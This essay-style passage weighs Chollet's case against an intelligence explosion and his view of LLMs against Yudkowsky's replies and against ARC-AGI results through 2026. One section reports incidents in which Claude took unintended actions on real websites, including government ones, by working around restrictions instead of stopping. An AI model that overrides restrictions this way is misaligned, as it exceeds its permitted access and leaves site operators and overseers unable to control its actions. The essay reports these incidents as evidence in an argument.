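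Yudkowsky objects that "all possible problems" includes worlds without patterns, whereas the real world has them. He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. It starts at 50% and can adapt to any fixed bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. A person can also notice that "heads, tails, tails" keeps repeating, a pattern Laplace's rule doesn't account for. The person is therefore the most general predictor of the three in a world with patterns, though nobody would beat chance over every conceivable sequence.

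He is right about the theorem. If it ruled out general intelligence in any useful sense, it would also rule out people being better problem-solvers than octopuses. How much experience a new system would need is still a practical question. Yudkowsky answers with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world, while a chemist testing a new drug has to wait to see how patients respond.

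Chollet also argues that if brains were the limiting factor, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power, and mostly they don't. He told Fridman that Einstein became Einstein because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that many equally gifted people may never do so. The passage also circulates separately as AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*.

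Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them reveal little about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. This answers the argument from genius well, but it shows only that much greater intelligence might bring much greater power.

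### Brains, tools and bottlenecks

Chollet thinks much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, and wrote that such an AI could not build something greater than itself any more "than any of us can". He added that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers to work with, but can't run new physical experiments. He wrote that even if progress became only fifty times faster, it would be hard to argue that brains had not been holding it back.

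Both men accept that bottlenecks limit some of the work, but they disagree about how much. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, making the rest a thousand times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of $1/(0.1 + 0.9/1000)$, or about ten. A fiftyfold speedup requires that only about 2% of the work stay at its old pace. Chollet is right that the slowest part soon takes up most of the time, but a tenfold speedup of AI research would still be a large change.

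His best evidence is science, which he calls the closest existing thing to a superhuman AI that improves itself. Science produces better computers and instruments, which help scientists do more science. But he thinks its progress has been roughly linear while the resources going into it have grown exponentially. He told Fridman that counts of papers and patents mainly reflect how many people work in science. As a better measure of output, he cited a study by Michael Nielsen that asked experts to rate the importance of discoveries over more than a century and found no clear rise.

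Chollet gives several explanations. Early researchers in a field take the easy discoveries, and later ones need longer training and more expensive equipment. Communication also becomes harder as the number of researchers grows, because ten researchers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. He calls the general effect "exponential friction" and compares it to a device that accelerates faster and faster until air resistance limits its speed. Without air, some other limit would apply, such as the speed of light.

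Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially, although any of its inputs could have run short. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up in recent decades, but blames human institutions. He adds that people have to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what it knows. Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, shares Chollet's doubt that intelligence alone confers power, but thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress.

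These are measures of different things. An economy can double in size without people understanding twice as much, and experts may find it hard to compare a discovery from 1920 with one from 1990 on a single scale. Chollet's claim about science is at least plausible for the period he describes.

But linear progress can be fast. Suppose each new step in a field takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If effort doubles every fifteen years, the field advances one step every fifteen years. If AI workers allow effort to double every year, the field advances one step a year. Progress is still linear, but fifteen times faster. The friction Chollet describes would prevent an explosion, but not a very large jump in speed.

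Chollet did not present any of this as conclusive. He told Fridman that he was questioning a dominant story and that his argument was not "a mathematical proof of anything". The essay's title contains the word "implausibility" on his website but "impossibility" in Yudkowsky's reply. Chollet also granted that people can accelerate any problem-solving process.

### Self-improvement in 2026

Part of the loop is now running at OpenAI, where AI coding agents help researchers build the next generation of models. Willison (2026), commenting on the company's account of its own research, described 2026 as the year these agents took off there.

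The essay *Lossy self-improvement* lists three further conditions for a full explosion. Models must keep producing better models, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. Chollet's point about friction is an objection to the last condition. The essay makes a similar objection and predicts a trend closer to linear than exponential, but it still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

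How long each round takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contains a mathematical argument that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for a round rapidly approaches zero. Imagine that every round doubles an AI's capability:

- If each round takes a year, growth is exponential.
- If the rounds take a year, half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years.
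- If they take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit. Growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

Training runs and chip factories take time, so rounds of self-improvement can't become instantaneous. This supports Chollet against the most extreme version of the explosion, but it doesn't support his expectation of linear progress, since a system that doubled its capability every month would still be growing exponentially.

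Recent measurements also fit badly with a straight line. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text, using its own code as the test. METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The speed-up covers less than a year and only one kind of measurement, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. Still, progress on this measure sped up, whereas Chollet's account suggests that friction should grow.

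Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend a related view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. This puts the main bottleneck in a different place. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new AI system delays the benefits to patients, but doesn't stop the system's developer from using it to build a better one.

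### Tool or agent

Chollet's remaining reason for calm would apply even to a very capable AI. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes to the November 2024 interview, he sees intelligence as only a tool for turning information into useful models, and thinks what matters is how people choose to use it. He regards building AGI as a scientific problem, not a religious quest. The interview ends with a few minutes on regulation, but the notes give only the heading for that part.

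In an earlier conversation with Fridman, Chollet compared belief in the singularity to religion, saying that it resembles myths in which an apocalypse leads to paradise. The resemblance may help explain why people like the story, but it doesn't show whether the story is true.

The distinction between intelligence and goals is sound. A model of a computer network, for example, does nothing on its own. But it becomes part of an agent when someone gives it a goal, such as retrieving a file, and connects it to software that carries out its suggestions and reports the results. The model itself stays the same. Developers routinely build such agents because they are useful, so the distinction offers little protection in practice.

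A harmless goal isn't enough protection either. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

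Anthropic assessed earlier incidents during cybersecurity exercises and found that the models had pursued nothing beyond the exercises they were given, and had sometimes tried to stop the task. It still called their actions misaligned, though it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Chollet can fairly say that people supplied the goals and the access, but "how we choose to use it" leaves out part of the problem, because people had not chosen the harmful methods.

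Boaz anticipated this kind of worry in 2017. He saw no use in treating algorithms as a new conscious species, but sided "with the alarmists" about technology that people can't fully predict and that could have very bad consequences.

Chollet has long taken seriously one example of such technology, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He told Fridman that these were already creating "very dangerous dynamics", even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Their makers had designed them to maximise engagement, and outrageous false stories often attract more of it than true ones. He feared that a totalitarian government could use the same systems deliberately to control opinion and behaviour. He also worried about biased algorithms and about how little people supervise the software they hand decisions to.

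His remedy was to let users choose an algorithm's goal. Someone might ask a video site to help them learn a subject quickly and accurately, and switch to another algorithm if the first seemed to be manipulating them. This would help when a company chooses a bad goal, but it would help less when an agent pursues the user's own goal by unacceptable means.

When Fridman asked about threats to humanity's existence, Chollet agreed that there were "concerning trends" but declined to make long-term predictions. He said nobody could yet see what the dangers of AI would be in fifty or a hundred years.

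## How listeners responded, and how the claims have fared since

There are few written responses to the MLST episodes, and most are friendly. In his notes to the 2021 interview, Scarfe credited Chollet with "a clarity of thought that I've never seen in any other human being" and wrote that the 2019 paper had a huge impact on his thinking. The physicist Steve Hsu reposted those notes in *Francois Chollet*, a post that drew no comments. Hsu enjoyed the discussion. He had gathered that some AI researchers found Chollet's views controversial, but he couldn't see why.

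A user who shared the AGI-24 keynote on the Effective Altruism Forum thought most experts agreed with Chollet. The user cited a 2025 survey of 475 experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A commenter asked how much of the talk OpenAI's newer models had made obsolete, and the user replied that it was still very relevant, as long as people also knew about those models. Toby's post on the same forum is about Chollet's June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, so it isn't evidence of how MLST's audience reacted.

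Some later guests have tested Chollet's ideas. In July 2026, Scarfe interviewed the ARC team of Tufa Labs, the show's sponsor. The team had recently won a prize for the best open-source entry so far in that year's contest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Its program, The Duck, plays each game by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). This approach is close to what Chollet recommends. But Tufa credited its gains to image input and better underlying language models, and found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse.

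### Reasoning models and the first ARC test

In the keynote, Chollet reported that most LLMs solved 5% to 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and the best solved 21%. Greenblatt's program-writing system, built on GPT-4o, reached 42%. The best score on the private puzzles then rose from 33% to 55.5% in the 2024 contest. Most participants used neural networks, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on program search. Test-time training reached 53.5%.

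OpenAI overtook them all in December 2024 with o3, a "reasoning model", meaning an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and noted that the GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, so the comparison with GPT-4o isn't entirely fair, but that can hardly explain so large a jump.

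Chollet suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, each a list of steps in ordinary language, and carries out the most promising one. For the puzzle with the red and blue objects, a chain might be "find the red object, find the blue one, and slide red towards blue until they touch". On this view, the chain is a program written in English. Chollet was speculating, because OpenAI had published little about how o3 worked.

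The idea of English programs did well when Jeremy Berman tried it directly. He had held the public record of 53.6% for two weeks before o3 beat it. His method, much like Greenblatt's, had an LLM write and revise Python programs. In 2025 he replaced the Python with plain English instructions and scored 79.6%. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he put the cost at $8.42 a puzzle, compared with $200 for o3.

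ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates strong systems from weak ones, and solving its puzzles now costs far less. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a Chinese model from July 2026 that scores 89.0% at two cents a puzzle, a ten-thousandth of what o3 cost.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the Grand Prize

By then Chollet had replaced the test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the coloured grids but removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and used tests on people to set the difficulty. Most puzzles now combine two or more rules. In an invented example, the number of holes in an object determines its colour, and its colour determines which wall it moves to, so a solver must find both rules to get the grid right.

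The models of early 2025 solved almost none of the new puzzles. The Decoder reported scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, and 1–2% for o3. These results support Chollet's warning that a good score on one test needn't reflect a general ability. The scores were also low partly because ARC Prize had set out to make puzzles that were easy for people and harder for AI.

The NVARC team from Nvidia had the top score in the 2025 contest, 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, attributes the result to test-time training and heavy use of synthetic puzzles. Contestants needed hundreds of thousands of these puzzles. Chollet's definition counts such practice as prior knowledge or experience, so a score achieved with it implies less intelligence than the same score achieved without it.

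A year later, on 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had beaten the test, scoring above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The score alone would not have earned him that prize. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the $275,000 Grand Prize goes to the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six criteria, while passing 85% unlocks a separate $150,000 bonus. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at roughly $450,000. First place paid $75,000, which with the full bonus makes $225,000, so he would have needed another large award to reach that total.

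Neither news report explains how Chen's system works, but *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The entry uses an open-source LLM with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run offline on four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. Several copies of the model work on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs. Another component then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

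This is recognisably the guided program search that Chollet had been asking for, but the language model does a surprising amount of it. Chollet had pictured a network suggesting promising moves to a separate search procedure. Here, the language model proposes the programs, writes them in full and selects what to try next.

AlexNot, another 2026 system, tests how far search can go without a neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, starting with hand-written detectors for basic notions such as objects and symmetry, then repeatedly altering its candidate programs and keeping the better ones. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035.

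Combined with NVARC's neural system, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the two methods together beat either alone. NVARC's own score of 24.03% came from the previous year's private ranking, so the 7.5-point gap is only a rough guide to what AlexNot added. The paper on program search reports a similar benefit from combining methods, on a smaller scale. An LLM solved 2 of 60 puzzles on its own, and a genetic algorithm that mutated and recombined the LLM's programs solved 4 more.

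These results show that symbolic search can find answers that a network misses, using very little compute. But AlexNot's 13% is far below what the leading LLM-based systems scored on the same test that year, so the results don't show that symbolic search is the better foundation.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the fixed examples with small games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a set of legal actions. With no instructions, the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and noticing what changes, then plan how to win. The score compares the number of actions on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This design is close to the interactive test that Chollet sketched in 2019.

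Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's launch and 7.78% in July. The July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the low score had puzzled the company.

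Memory turned out to explain much of the result. ARC Prize's harness, the software that shows the game to a model and passes back its moves, discarded the model's private reasoning between moves. OpenAI kept that reasoning and condensed the history when it grew too long. The score rose to 38.3%, above the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

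Chollet accepted the change. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he said general-purpose settings were fair if they were available to every customer and "not developed for ARC-AGI-3". He thought comparing companies that use different settings could be a problem, but was acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning.

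| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the case. The adapter only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as the human players could, and gives it no information about the games. The adapter score is therefore better for comparing the model with people, though the standard score is better for comparing companies.

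How the models win matters as much to Chollet's argument as their scores. In July, Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. With Claude models, Schema reached 99% on the public games, partly because it reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the higher score. By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without Schema. It wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

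### "Near-zero intelligence"

That last result is hard to reconcile with the "near-zero intelligence" that Chollet attributed to LLMs in November 2024. The phrase was too strong even then, since GPT-4o had already proposed workable programs for unfamiliar puzzles. If intelligence means learning new tasks from little information, the phrase is plainly wrong for the reasoning models of 2026.

Chollet's one remaining defence within his own formula is that prior knowledge counts against a system, and these models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But nobody can calculate how much of it helps with a given game. Chollet had also used low ARC scores as evidence that the models lacked intelligence, so high scores have to count as evidence that they have some.

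Evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, and no model could have memorised a proof that didn't exist. Under the kaleidoscope hypothesis, intelligence recombines old pieces to deal with something new, so such proofs would show intelligence even if, as a sceptic might say, they only recombine known techniques.

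Chollet's complaint about brittleness still has some support. In ARC Prize's puzzle-by-puzzle results, the DeepSeek model solved several ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at its middle reasoning setting but failed them at its highest. A solver that understood a rule well shouldn't lose it by reasoning for longer. However, the model is cheap and not among the strongest, and some of the difference may be chance.

### Was scaling enough?

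His prediction that scaling alone would not suffice has held up better. If "scaling" means training ever larger models to predict text, the ARC results support him. After years of such scaling, the GPT series had reached only 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4.5, a very large model without o3's kind of reasoning, scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. The breakthrough came when models began to spend time working on each problem. Chollet was still making the point in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

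Chollet treats reasoning models as confirmation of his theory. They adapt while they run, using methods that resemble program synthesis, and in The Decoder's account this bears out his view that intelligence is a process of adaptation and not a store of knowledge. The opposite reading is that o3 and its successors are language models with further training. They grew out of the technology that Chollet had blamed for setting back progress towards AGI, and they learned to search without a separate symbolic engine.

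DeepSeek's results help separate the effect of training from the effect of time spent thinking. The model scored 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its lowest reasoning setting and 89.0% at its highest. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its scores ranged from 46.0% to 61.4%. More thinking clearly helps, especially on hard puzzles, but most of the ability is there at the lowest setting. The model still reasons at that setting, so the results don't show that it could manage without any search. They do suggest that training taught it which ideas are worth trying, the part of Chollet's programme he always assigned to neural networks.

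Chollet correctly identified what the models of 2024 lacked, but he overestimated how hard it would be to add. Listeners would have forecast the next two years well if they took his keynote to mean that models needed to reason and adapt at the moment of use, but poorly if they took it to mean that LLMs were a dead end.

### Who made the breakthrough

Chollet also said in 2024 that outsiders would probably make the next breakthrough, but OpenAI, the most prominent company in the field, made it within months of his keynote.

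Outsiders have still contributed a good deal. Berman set records on his own. According to ARC Prize, the top paper award in 2025 went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's work on a tiny recursive network with about 7 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions or more in leading LLMs. In 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Small teams have been good at making ARC solutions cheap and open, but several of the best entries depend on language models that large companies trained. Tufa and Frieder both used versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.
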